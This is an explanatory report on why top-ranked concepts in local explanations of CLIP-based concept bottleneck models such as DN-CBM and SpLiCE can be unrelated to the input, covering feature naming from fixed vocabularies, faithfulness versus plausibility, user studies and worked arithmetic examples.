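# When the Top-Ranked Concepts in a Local Explanation Have No Link to the Input

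## What a concept explanation claims, and the ways its top concept can be wrong

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For image classifiers, a common form is a short list of words, called concepts, ranked by how much each contributed to the prediction. For the prediction "crosswalk", the list might begin with "street" and "intersection". Sometimes the top concept describes nothing in the image. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case for DN-CBM, the image classifier it introduces. DN-CBM classified a photograph of a lagoon as a natural lake, and the top concept was "canoeing", though nobody in the photograph is canoeing.

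The older alternative to a list of concepts is a heat map that shows which pixels mattered. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that pixel weights are too low-level for human readers, who tend to think in concepts. They describe an experiment in which 50 people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With heat maps, 52% got it right, which is close to chance, and with concept scores almost everyone did. People therefore read concept names as reasons, and a top-ranked concept unrelated to the input will mislead them.

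### From a photograph to a ranked list

A neural network represents an image or a text as an embedding, a list of numbers. DN-CBM starts from the embeddings of CLIP, a family of models that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both produce embeddings of the same length, so that a program can compare a picture directly with a word. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings a and b:

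cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both have length one, it equals their dot product, a · b. According to *Generative Models* (2026), each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes all N × N similarities, and adjusts the encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatched ones score low. The only supervision is which text came with which image. A caption that mentions canoeing is therefore matched to the whole picture, including the lake and trees, and nothing in the objective separates the canoe from the water under it.

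DN-CBM is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, using concepts that people had specified in advance. *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) surveys more than 100 papers from the fast-growing literature since then. Instead of specifying concepts in advance, Rao and colleagues extracted them from CLIP itself. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many, to turn CLIP's 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features. The SAE is trained to rebuild the original embedding accurately while keeping total activation low. Each feature is then named with the closest word from a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words.

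For a given image, every feature has an activation c, which is zero or positive and measures how strongly the feature registers. A linear classifier holds one weight w for each pairing of a feature with a class. The contribution of a concept to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight, and the score of the class is the sum over all h features:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₕcₕ

The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Rao and colleagues trained this last layer without a bias term (a constant added regardless of the input), so the contributions add up exactly to the score. Here is the arithmetic for an imaginary lagoon photograph with five active features, using illustrative numbers.

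| Concept | Activation | Weight for "natural lake" | Contribution | Weight for "lagoon" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canoeing | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| lake | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| trees | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| reflection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| beach | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.80 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Class score | | | 3.45 | | 3.22 |

"Natural lake" has the highest score, by 0.23, and its explanation lists "canoeing" first. "Trees" has the strongest activation but only the third-largest contribution, because its weight is small. Setting the "canoeing" activation to zero changes the scores to 1.65 for "natural lake" and 2.82 for "lagoon", so the prediction becomes "lagoon", which is correct. "Beach" separates the two classes most, favouring "lagoon" by 1.92, but a list of the largest positive contributions to "natural lake" would leave it out.

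Published lists look similar. For a crosswalk, Rao and colleagues' conference slides show "street" at +1.26, "intersection" at +0.75, "chinatown" at +0.70 and "sunlight" at +0.48, which are the first few terms of a longer sum.

### Three claims in every line

A line such as "canoeing +1.80" combines three claims. The first is that the feature responds to canoeing across many images, which justifies its name. The second is that this photograph contains canoeing. The third is that the feature raised the score for "natural lake" by 1.80.

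The arithmetic guarantees only the claim about the computation. Replacing the word "canoeing" in the table with "truth", or with a random string of letters, would not change any of the numbers, because the classifier multiplies activations by weights and does not use the words. A contribution can therefore be exactly right even when the feature has the wrong name and the named thing is not in the picture.

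Even the number is not always exact, because many methods extract concepts from a finished network that does not use them to predict, and then have to estimate how much each one mattered. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) contrasts such estimates with its own design, in which the class score is by construction a sum of concept contributions. In one image, for example, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The network also breaks each concept's activation down into contributions from individual pixels, a step DN-CBM lacks, so a user can see which part of the image activated the concept.

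Work on language models separates the claims in a similar way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in two ways. An observational test checked whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts the description covers. An intervention test checked whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the observational test and showed little or no causal effect. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also treats being named and being faithful as separate requirements, and finds no earlier method that meets both without modifying the model.

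This report uses the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing the model computed. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

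"Canoeing" scores badly on plausibility, but that alone is not evidence that it is unfaithful. Nor is a concept shown to be faithful because a reader can find a way to make sense of it. For a junkyard image, DN-CBM listed "toaster" at +0.83. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the corroded surface in the picture, and Mahajan (2026), in *Discover-then-name*, repeats that reading. It may be correct, but the support for it is that it sounds reasonable. The paper's captions sort concepts into things present in the image, things that look similar, higher-level ideas and things associated with the class, and these categories are so broad that most words would fit at least one.

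The exact sum makes the explanation faithful to the last step, from activations to score, but it doesn't explain why CLIP's image encoder and the SAE together gave "canoeing" an activation of 2.0. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a model because its designers call it inherently interpretable. Their warning is supported by work on concept bottleneck models, where *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found early on that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies, which, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

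### Four diagnoses

When an unrelated word tops the list, the simplest possibility is that the feature responds to something in the image but has the wrong name. An example would be a feature that responds to calm inland water but is labelled "canoeing". The naming step always assigns the nearest available word, so every feature gets a name whether or not any word fits. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to reproduce DN-CBM's results and concluded that many active features appear misaligned with their names. The text of the conference slides contains a likely example. For the prediction "bee eater", a small colourful bird, the top concept is "gentoo", a species of penguin, at +3.44, ahead of "parrot" at +2.63. The feature may well respond to birds of some kind, for which "gentoo" was the closest word.

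In a false detection, by contrast, the name suits the feature and most images that activate it do show canoeing, but this time it activated on an image with no canoe. CLIP is prone to this error. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that, within a class, images with a given concept and images without it had nearly identical average scores.

Or the model may really rely on a cue that only correlates with the class. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training images show landbirds only on land and waterbirds only on water, while its test images mix the two. They trained a classifier with five concepts per class. For waterbirds these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and, again, "canoeing"; for landbirds they were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". The classifier got 82.8% of test images right,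 but only 57.5% of waterbirds on land. Switching off the five non-bird concepts raised these figures to 89.4% and 71.3%, while switching off the bird concepts instead lowered them to 60.8% and 28.8%. So the classifier did rely on the background, and a user who saw "forest" near the top of the list for a bird would have learned something true about the classifier. The experiment does not isolate the effect of "canoeing", because all five non-bird concepts, including the unexplained "clic", were switched off together.

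The last possibility is that the top concept is an artefact of how the SAE was trained. One SAE might rebuild the lagoon's embedding out of "lake" and "boat", and another, equally accurate, out of "canoeing" and "trees". The contributions would sum exactly in both. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports that small changes in an SAE's sparsity, size, starting values or training schedule lead to very different decompositions with similar reconstruction error. If a top concept disappears when the SAE is retrained with a new random seed, it is specific to the original run.

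Of the four, only reliance on a correlated cue is a fault in the model that the explanation reports correctly. A false detection can also be a fault in the model, because a bottleneck model uses concept scores to compute its answer, and a false score can make that answer wrong, as "canoeing" does in the worked example. But the explanation then misdescribes the fault, since it names a canoe where there is only water. More than one diagnosis can also apply at once. In the Waterbirds classifier, "canoeing" probably stands for water, which would make it a poor name for a background that the model does use.

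The importance of a wrong concept also depends on how much it contributes to the prediction. *CLIP-Free, Label-Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) acknowledges that its explanations contain incorrect semantic associations, but puts their share at about 0.01% of the total prediction score. A wrong concept with so small a share hardly affects the prediction, whatever produced it. The top concept in a list ranked by contribution seldom has a share that small.

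### What looking at the picture can settle

For the lagoon, Rao and colleagues suspect that photographs of canoeing usually show lakes and that CLIP or DN-CBM picked up the connection, which would make "canoeing" a false detection. It is about as plausible that the feature responds to stretches of water and was given the wrong name. "Canoeing" also appears in their explanations for a raft and a boathouse, and among the typical concepts for dams, as one would expect of such a feature. This is weak evidence, since several features can share one name and the boathouse result comes from a different version of CLIP. Looking at the photograph can't settle the question, because both explanations are consistent with the absence of a canoe.

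Their "plane" case has the same structure. DN-CBM classified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, with "plane" among the top concepts and no plane in the image. Rao and colleagues again point to correlations that CLIP learnt. But the feature might equally respond to the interior of terminals, in which case it detected something that was in the image but had a misleading name. One could tell these apart by checking whether the other images that activate the feature most strongly show aircraft or waiting halls. To test whether the feature tipped the decision, one would remove its contribution from every class score and see which class has the highest score.

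The other two words come from correct classifications, and neither ranked first. For an image of a football field, "nfl" ranked first and "districts" ranked lower. Rao and colleagues could find no association between "districts" and anything in the image, but there may be one. In American school sports, "districts" is a common name for a regional championship, and web captions of playing fields could easily contain the word. This is a guess, but the link may lie in the captions that CLIP trained on, so failing to see one in the image proves little.

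For a brass memorial plaque, the top concept was "funeral", which makes sense, and "truth" came lower on the list. Rao and colleagues judge that the model detected "truth" incorrectly. It is hard to say what a correct detection would have been, because a photograph can show whether a canoe is present but not whether truth is. The claim about the image therefore can't be tested. We can still test whether the feature responds consistently to something, perhaps engraved lettering, whether it reappears in a second training run, and how much of the score depends on it.

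## How a word gets attached to an internal feature

DN-CBM learns its features without using words and names them afterwards. Each name is a guess at what the feature stands for, chosen from a fixed list.

### Learning features without words

The sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder multiplies an image embedding a by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives the activations c₁ to cₕ. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding by adding up h learned vectors, one per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation:

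â = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₕpₕ

Each p is the dictionary vector of its feature. Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖â − a‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt embedding, and the second is the total activation, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the rebuilt embedding less accurate.

Rao and colleagues trained the SAE on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, without using the captions. They tried several learning rates, values of λ and numbers of features, and kept the version whose rebuilt embeddings worked best when CLIP classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, without further training. This criterion favours features that preserve information, but it does not measure whether a person could say what any feature stands for. Rao and colleagues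 acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee interpretable features, though they found many that were easy to interpret.

### The nearest word always wins

A dictionary vector is what the decoder would produce if only that feature were active, at strength one. It is therefore the same kind of object as an image embedding, and Rao and colleagues reasoned that it should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP would expect in the caption. They embedded every vocabulary word v with CLIP's text encoder T and gave each feature the word with the highest cosine similarity:

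name = arg max over v of cos(p, T(v))

"Arg max" here means the word with the highest similarity. The paper's formula has "arg min", which would select the least similar word, but this is evidently a mistake, since the overview figure and the text around the formula both describe the closest match.

To see what the rule does with a poor match, suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 1,024 and the vocabulary had three words: "bridge" at (1, 0, 0), "tree" at (0, 1, 0) and "truth" at (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Feature A has the dictionary vector (0.96, 0.28, 0) and feature B has (0.10, 0.08, 0.99).

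| Feature | Similarity to "bridge" | Similarity to "tree" | Similarity to "truth" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.80 | bridge |
| B | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.12 | bridge |

Feature A fits its name well. Feature B points almost entirely along the third axis, where the vocabulary has no word, but it is also labeled "bridge" because 0.10 is more than 0.08. A reader of the explanation would see the same word for both. If someone adds "engraving" to the vocabulary at (0, 0.6, 0.8), feature B's label changes to "engraving", with a similarity of 0.84, although nothing in the model has changed.

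The forced choice predates DN-CBM. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names individual neurons in an image network by comparing the images that activate a neuron with the images that CLIP matches to each word. *CoSy* (2024) writes this rule as an arg max over a fixed set of concepts, so *CLIP-Dissect* also returns a word for every neuron. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, *CLIP-Dissect* reports good descriptions for 65.5% on average, which leaves about a third with names that did not fit well.

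The similarities are also hard to interpret. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate cones. Two images tend to have a clearly positive similarity, as do two captions, but an image and a caption tend to have a similarity closer to zero. Their method, SpLiCE, which describes an image as a weighted sum of a few words, subtracts the average embedding of each kind before comparing them. DN-CBM's naming formula does not make this correction, so a name with a low similarity may still be a good match, and no particular value separates good names from bad ones.

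### Where the 20,000 words come from

Rao and colleagues take their vocabulary from CLIP-Dissect, according to the instructions for their code. The credits in uithub's copy of the *CLIP-Dissect* repository list google-10000-english, a set of word lists on GitHub, as the source of those words.

According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *google-10000-english* README, Google processed about a trillion words from public web pages and discarded every word that occurred fewer than 200 times, leaving 13.6 million distinct words. The computer scientist Peter Norvig published the most frequent third of a million, in lower case and with their counts, in *Natural Language Corpus Data*. The compiler of the GitHub list kept the top 10,000 and deleted the counts, and a volunteer removed duplicates. The list includes swear words, but separate versions omit them. The compiler suggests using it for typing practice.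 Documentation for a data package, *20k most common words in the English language*, traces the 20,000-word version to the same Google corpus.

None of these steps tested whether an entry was an English word or whether a photograph could show it. A frequency list on the Hungarian site komal.hu, probably derived from the same counts, suggests what kinds of entries remained. It contains "url", "downloads", "hosting", "subscribe" and "submit", which look like text from web page menus and buttons, and the month abbreviations "apr" and "jul". Another komal.hu list contains the fragment "er" and the single letters "j" and "u".

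"Clic" probably entered the vocabulary this way. It is the French and Spanish word for a mouse click, and it was one of the landbird concepts in the Waterbirds classifier. Rao and colleagues trained that classifier with a strong penalty on its weights and then set all but the five largest weights for each class to zero. The feature called "clic" therefore had one of the five largest of the 8,192 weights for "Landbird". Something about the feature helped the classifier recognise landbirds, but we can't tell what it was from the name.

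The missing meaning also affected the experiment, because Rao and colleagues used the assigned names to decide which concepts to count as non-bird, and they counted "clic" as one. If the feature responds to small perching birds, it was in the wrong group, and nobody could have known this from the word.

Web text also influences which meaning of a word the text encoder learns. *CLIP-Free, Label-Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that, with the 20,000 common words as the concept set, the class "drake", a male duck, was linked to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. Few web pages discuss gentoo penguins, so "Gentoo", the top concept in DN-CBM's explanation for a bee eater, may be in the vocabulary because it is also the name of a version of the Linux operating system.

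The unfiltered list causes a less obvious problem when it contains the class names. Rao and colleagues note that "cliffs" is among the top concepts for the class "cliff", and "harbor" for "harbor". They left such words in because their method does not assume that the classes are known in advance. When "cliffs" is given as the explanation for "cliff", it is relevant to the image, but the reader learns very little about why the model predicted that class.

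### Caption words and lists written by language models

SpLiCE draws its vocabulary from the kind of text that CLIP learns from. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and text. The phrases can express concepts such as "birthday party", which no entry in the 20,000-word list could.

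Bhalla and colleagues removed captions marked as unsuitable for work, then pruned the vocabulary until no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which eliminates many near-synonyms and alternative spellings. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding was more than 0.9 similar to the average of its two words' embeddings, since it would add little. None of these filters removes words that are abstract or that describe nothing visible, so an abstract word that is common in captions can stay. They see the light curation as an advantage because a list with few outside assumptions can reveal CLIP's own biases and mistakes.

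Other concept bottleneck models start from the classes. Their designers ask a language model such as GPT-3 which features are useful for recognising a hen, for example, and then use CLIP to score each image for those features. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in such lists. Many entries are not visual, so an image encoder can hardly detect them, and many combine several attributes in one long phrase, so nobody can tell which one the model used. One of these methods, Label-Free CBM, deletes entries that are too long or too similar to others, and then those that CLIP responds to weakly. An entry can still pass both filters if CLIP responds to it for the wrong reason.

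A list of concepts that a language model associates with a class will rarely contain an unrelated word such as "clic". Its errors are harder to notice than those from a general vocabulary, where unrelated words at least look wrong. If the model lists "lays eggs" for a hen, the phrase is true of hens and looks like a sensible reason, even though the photograph shows no eggs being laid.

He and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. They started from Norvig's web frequencies, the same source as the 20,000-word list, but kept only adjectives and nouns. They combined these into two-word phrases, used relational expressions such as "made of" to build longer ones, and removed any candidate containing a class name. Then they compared the remaining candidates with unlabelled photographs, by default 200,000 from ImageNet. They recorded the five candidates most similar to each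 photograph and kept the 500 that came up most often for each class. With the same version of CLIP, the resulting classifier got 84.1% of ImageNet images right, against 83.6% for DN-CBM, so the stricter vocabulary did not reduce accuracy.

The grammatical filter would remove "clic" unless the software classified it as a noun. "Truth" and "districts" are nouns, so they would pass. The second filter would then keep or remove them depending on how often CLIP ranked them among the five best matches for a photograph, so it relies on the same similarities that produced the questionable names.

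### When the right word is missing

Rao and colleagues tested how much a feature's name depends on the vocabulary. Two of their SAE features were both named "bridges", but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature was given the correct one. When they instead removed "bridges", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon". The rule had picked the nearest remaining words, since Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge. But an explanation for a photo of a bridge in Ohio would then list "prague" as a reason.

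Two features named "tree" also changed names. When longer phrases were available, they became "christmas tree" and "tree in field", and when "tree" was removed, they became "ornaments" and "branches". "Ornaments" would still make sense for many pictures of Christmas trees. Removing one word from the vocabulary can therefore give a feature anything from a slightly narrow name to the name of a city a thousand miles away.

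In these cases the features were good but badly named. Rao and colleagues selected these few examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the 8,192 features are misnamed for this reason. But they make it more plausible that a feature for calm inland water could be named "canoeing". A vocabulary of single words has no entry for "lake with wooded banks", and "canoeing" may well be closer to that scene in CLIP's embedding space than "water" is.

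### Asking people whether the names fit

To test the names more widely, Rao and colleagues ran a user study with 24 features. Fifteen came from the SAE, and the other nine were individual dimensions of CLIP's image embedding, named from the same vocabulary with CLIP-Dissect. The researchers ranked all 8,192 SAE features by alignment, their term for the similarity between a feature's dictionary vector and its name, and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. They drew three CLIP features from each of the corresponding groups.

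Rao and colleagues circulated a survey internally and received 22 responses. Participants saw the name of each feature with twelve images, the four that activated it most strongly in each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it accurately. They could answer "not applicable" to the second question if they found no common concept. One of the practice examples was a feature called "specified", whose images had nothing obvious in common.

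Participants rated the SAE features as clearly more consistent than the CLIP features, and their names as generally more accurate. For both kinds of feature, consistency fell as alignment fell, and the poor ratings in the lowest-alignment group suggested that some features match no concept a person would recognise. Some other features had consistent images but inaccurate names, as in the bridge experiment, so low alignment can also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word.

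The direction of the result is believable, but the study is too small to estimate how often either problem occurs. Twenty-two people rated the features, but each alignment group contained only five SAE features. The bottom group represents about a quarter of the SAE, so even a moderate failure rate there would affect hundreds of features. Participants also saw the word while judging whether the images belonged together, which may have helped them find a connection. The images were those that activated each feature most strongly, and a feature that looks coherent in them can still respond to other things at the more moderate strengths that occur in ordinary photographs.

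### Testing a description by predicting activations

Two studies from 2026 use a stricter test. If a description is accurate, someone who knows only the description should be able to predict which new images activate the feature.

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, to describe features. They showed it pictures that activated a feature and pictures that did not, and asked for a short description. They then gave it that description and new pictures, up to 100 with the feature active and 100 without, and asked whether the description applied to each. They scored the answers with F1, which falls with both missed and false detections and would be about 50% for random guessing. With the best settings for each dataset, SAE features scored 67.2% on synthetic faces, 69.9% on tissue slides and 71.2%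 on satellite images.

These figures are better than chance but far from reliable. The low scores are not due only to the model writing poor descriptions. When Meissen and colleagues used directions trained to detect labelled facial attributes, the generated descriptions scored 85.2%, nearly as high as the true labels at 88.2%. The model could therefore describe a direction well when it corresponded to a known concept. Many SAE features may have no accurate short description. GPT-4.1 both wrote and applied the descriptions, so the test could miss a misunderstanding that the model made twice.

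They also found that the strongest activations can mislead. Describing features from only the images that activated them most strongly reduced the score to 63.6% on tissue slides and 65.0% on satellite images. One feature for pale staining responded most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. This is a reason for caution about the DN-CBM user study, which relied on the most strongly activating images.

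Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided images into a grid, had one model caption each square, and gave the captions to a language model along with a feature's activations. The language model proposed a concept and then predicted the feature's activations on other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE's reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings. SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, but a small error does not indicate that anyone can describe the features.

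Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the method does measure something. In a survey of 16 people, automatic and human scores for two features correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, with a wide margin of error. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that a low score may result from poor captions or obscure features. Other common measures of SAE interpretability did not agree with this score and mostly did not agree with each other, so it is hard to identify well-named features with any single measure.

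Neither study tested DN-CBM's features, and most of the image models they used, unlike CLIP, were not trained on text. Their scores therefore don't show how often DN-CBM's names are wrong.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is a similarity threshold below which a feature gets no name. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep "bridge" for feature A and reject it for feature B. Rao and colleagues describe no such threshold for their explanations, but they used one when they compared features with the 102 labelled attributes in the SUN Attributes scene dataset, because many features had no counterpart among the labels. Even with the threshold, the overlap between predicted and labelled attributes was 18.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 22.0 when they matched images to the attribute names directly with CLIP.

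The user study supports using a similarity threshold, since poorly aligned features were less consistent. But the threshold has to be set from human ratings or labelled data, separately for each version of CLIP and each vocabulary. A longer vocabulary raises the best similarity of every feature, including those that match nothing, because there are more words to try. A threshold also does not filter out a feature that has a suitable name but activates on the wrong image.

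It is better to keep a feature that fails the threshold in the explanation and show it as "unnamed feature", with its contribution and a few images that activate it at different strengths. Deleting it from the classifier changes the predictions, and deleting it only from the explanation hides part of the sum. An explanation with an unnamed feature would be less pleasant to read, but users would learn that the model relied on something the method cannot name, which for "clic" would have been more informative than the name. The idea of withholding a name is not new, since *CLIP-Dissect* discusses how to decide whether a neuron is interpretable at all.

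Cleaning the vocabulary is risky because, without a threshold, it can remove the only visible sign that a name is bad. If someone deletes "clic", the feature takes the next closest word, just as the bridge features became "prague" and "lisbon". The new word may be an ordinary noun that nobody questions, so cleaning makes explanations more plausible whether or not it makes them more accurate. Adding words is safer, though it can't help a feature whose images have nothing in common. It corrected the names of the bridge and tree features, and phrases of two or three words would help with scenes that single words can't express.

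Multimodal models, which accept both images and text, can describe a feature without being limited to a fixed list, for example as "still water with trees behind it" instead of "lake" or "canoeing". Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, and newer ones may well write better descriptions. They will still produce a fluent sentence for a feature that has no consistent meaning, unless the instructions allow them to decline, so each description needs a test on images that the model did not see when writing it. Meissen and colleagues found that showing 24 example images instead of one raised the score on synthetic faces from 48.2% to 60.9%, and that including images without the feature also helped. Both changes take little compute compared with training the SAE, and the score on unseen images could appear beside the feature's name in the explanation.

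## How a sparse decomposition into words chooses its top words

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Its features are words from the start, so they don't have to be learned and then named. Unrelated words still appear near the top of its lists because SpLiCE selects words that help to rebuild the embedding, and these don't always describe the picture.

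### Rebuilding an embedding from words

Let z be the image embedding and C a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of 15,000 words and phrases from web captions. SpLiCE looks for a list of weights w, one per word and none of them negative, that makes the following as small as possible:

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the rebuilt embedding Cw and the real one. The second is the sum of the weights, multiplied by 2λ. DN-CBM's sparse autoencoder has a similar loss but learns its dictionary from images, whereas SpLiCE uses a fixed dictionary and solves for the weights separately for each image. SpLiCE's weights correspond to DN-CBM's activations, not to the weights in its classifier.

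Bhalla and colleagues aim to find the smallest number of words whose sum has a cosine similarity to z of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Minimising the number of words directly is impractical, so they use a standard substitute and penalise the sum of the weights. Each unit of weight adds the same penalty, and a word that reduces the error by less than that penalty per unit of weight gets a weight of exactly zero. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, most datasets give 5 to 20 words per image.

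Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also gives a word and the same word preceded by "not" similar embeddings rather than opposite ones, with an average similarity of 0.87. When the researchers allowed negative weights, the rebuilt embeddings improved slightly, but the words matched human captions less well because those with negative weights often named things that were not in the picture.

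Because SpLiCE doesn't allow negative weights, it has to correct for the gap between image and text embeddings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* uses the term "concept cone" for the set of all non-negative sums of a given set of vectors. CLIP's image embeddings lie outside the narrow cone of its word embeddings, so SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding. It estimates the image average from the COCO photo collection and the word average from its own vocabulary, then rescales every embedding to length one. Afterwards, the average similarity is zero between two images, between two captions, and between an image and a caption.

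The words in a SpLiCE list therefore describe how an image differs from an average COCO photograph. To see what subtracting the average removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image itself and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". They conclude that the subtraction removes little beyond the fact that the input is a picture. X-rays all differ from COCO photographs in the same way, so the same few words would probably appear in every X-ray's list unless someone recalculated the average for them.

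### What has to be true for this to work

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which an image embedding would be a sparse, non-negative sum of text embeddings:

1. Each image or text involves only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings depend on these concepts and on nothing else, such as lighting, camera angle or the choice between two synonyms.
3. Embeddings are linear in the concepts, so that a dog on a beach is a dog part plus a beach part.
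4. The image encoder and the text encoder produce the same embedding for the same concepts.

The proof in their appendix uses a fifth condition, that each concept's vector is the embedding of a single word. They do not claim that the conditions hold exactly, and the need for centring shows that the two encoders are not fully aligned.

They consider linearity the most critical condition and tested it by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas. If CLIP were linear, the embedding of the canvas would be close to the average of the two separate embeddings. For ImageNet photographs, the best-fitting weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to the expected half each, but the fitted sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the real embedding. No weighted sum of the two image embeddings could therefore account for about 42% of the canvas embedding's squared length. The similarity was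 higher for joined captions, at 0.88. Linearity is a reasonable approximation for CLIP, but a decomposition into words has to leave the considerable remainder unexplained or find words that happen to fit it.

Even if all the conditions held, the proof would establish only that a sum made of the true concepts exists, not that minimising the objective would find it. The vocabulary has 15,000 words and the embedding has only 512 numbers, so many other sums may come equally close to the embedding, and some may need less total weight.

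### Why "tiger" removes "animal"

The problem can arise with only three words. Suppose the centred embedding of a tiger photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to "tiger", 0.6 to "animal" and 0.4 to a word unrelated to the picture. "Tiger" and "animal" have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, and the unrelated word has a similarity of 0 to both. All the vectors have length one, and λ is 0.25. These similarities are higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.

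Let r = z − Cw be the part of the embedding that the current weights leave unexplained. When the weight of word j increases, the objective changes at the rate

−2(cⱼ · r) + 2λ

where cⱼ is the word's embedding. At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every word with a positive weight, since otherwise a small change in the weight would lower the objective. So cⱼ · r = λ for those words. A weight of zero can only increase, so for the remaining words it is enough that an increase would not help, which means cⱼ · r ≤ λ. The objective is convex, like a bowl, so any weights that satisfy both conditions are a minimum.

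Consider a solution that uses "tiger" and the unrelated word. Because these are at right angles, neither affects the other's equation:

tiger: 0.9 − w = 0.25, so w = 0.65

unrelated word: 0.4 − w = 0.25, so w = 0.15

"Animal" can stay at zero because its similarity to the unexplained part is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.145, which is below 0.25. The solution is therefore valid.

| Word | Similarity to the image | Similarity to the unexplained part | Weight |
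|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.65 |
| animal | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0 |
| unrelated word | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.15 |

The list for this photograph would be "tiger" followed by the unrelated word. "Animal" describes the picture and is more similar to it than the unrelated word is, but "tiger" already accounts for most of what "animal" could add. Only the unrelated word covers the part of the embedding that resembles it. Moving the 0.15 from the unrelated word to "animal" would raise the objective from 0.555 to about 0.63.

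A smaller penalty would not give "animal" any weight, because for any λ up to 0.9, that word's similarity to the unexplained part is 0.7λ − 0.03, which is always less than λ. Raising λ to 0.4 would at least remove the unrelated word by reducing its weight to zero. At λ = 0.25, "animal" would need a similarity to the image of more than 0.705 to get any weight, while the unrelated word needs only 0.25. Words that overlap with the main subject therefore have to be much more similar to the image than words that don't.

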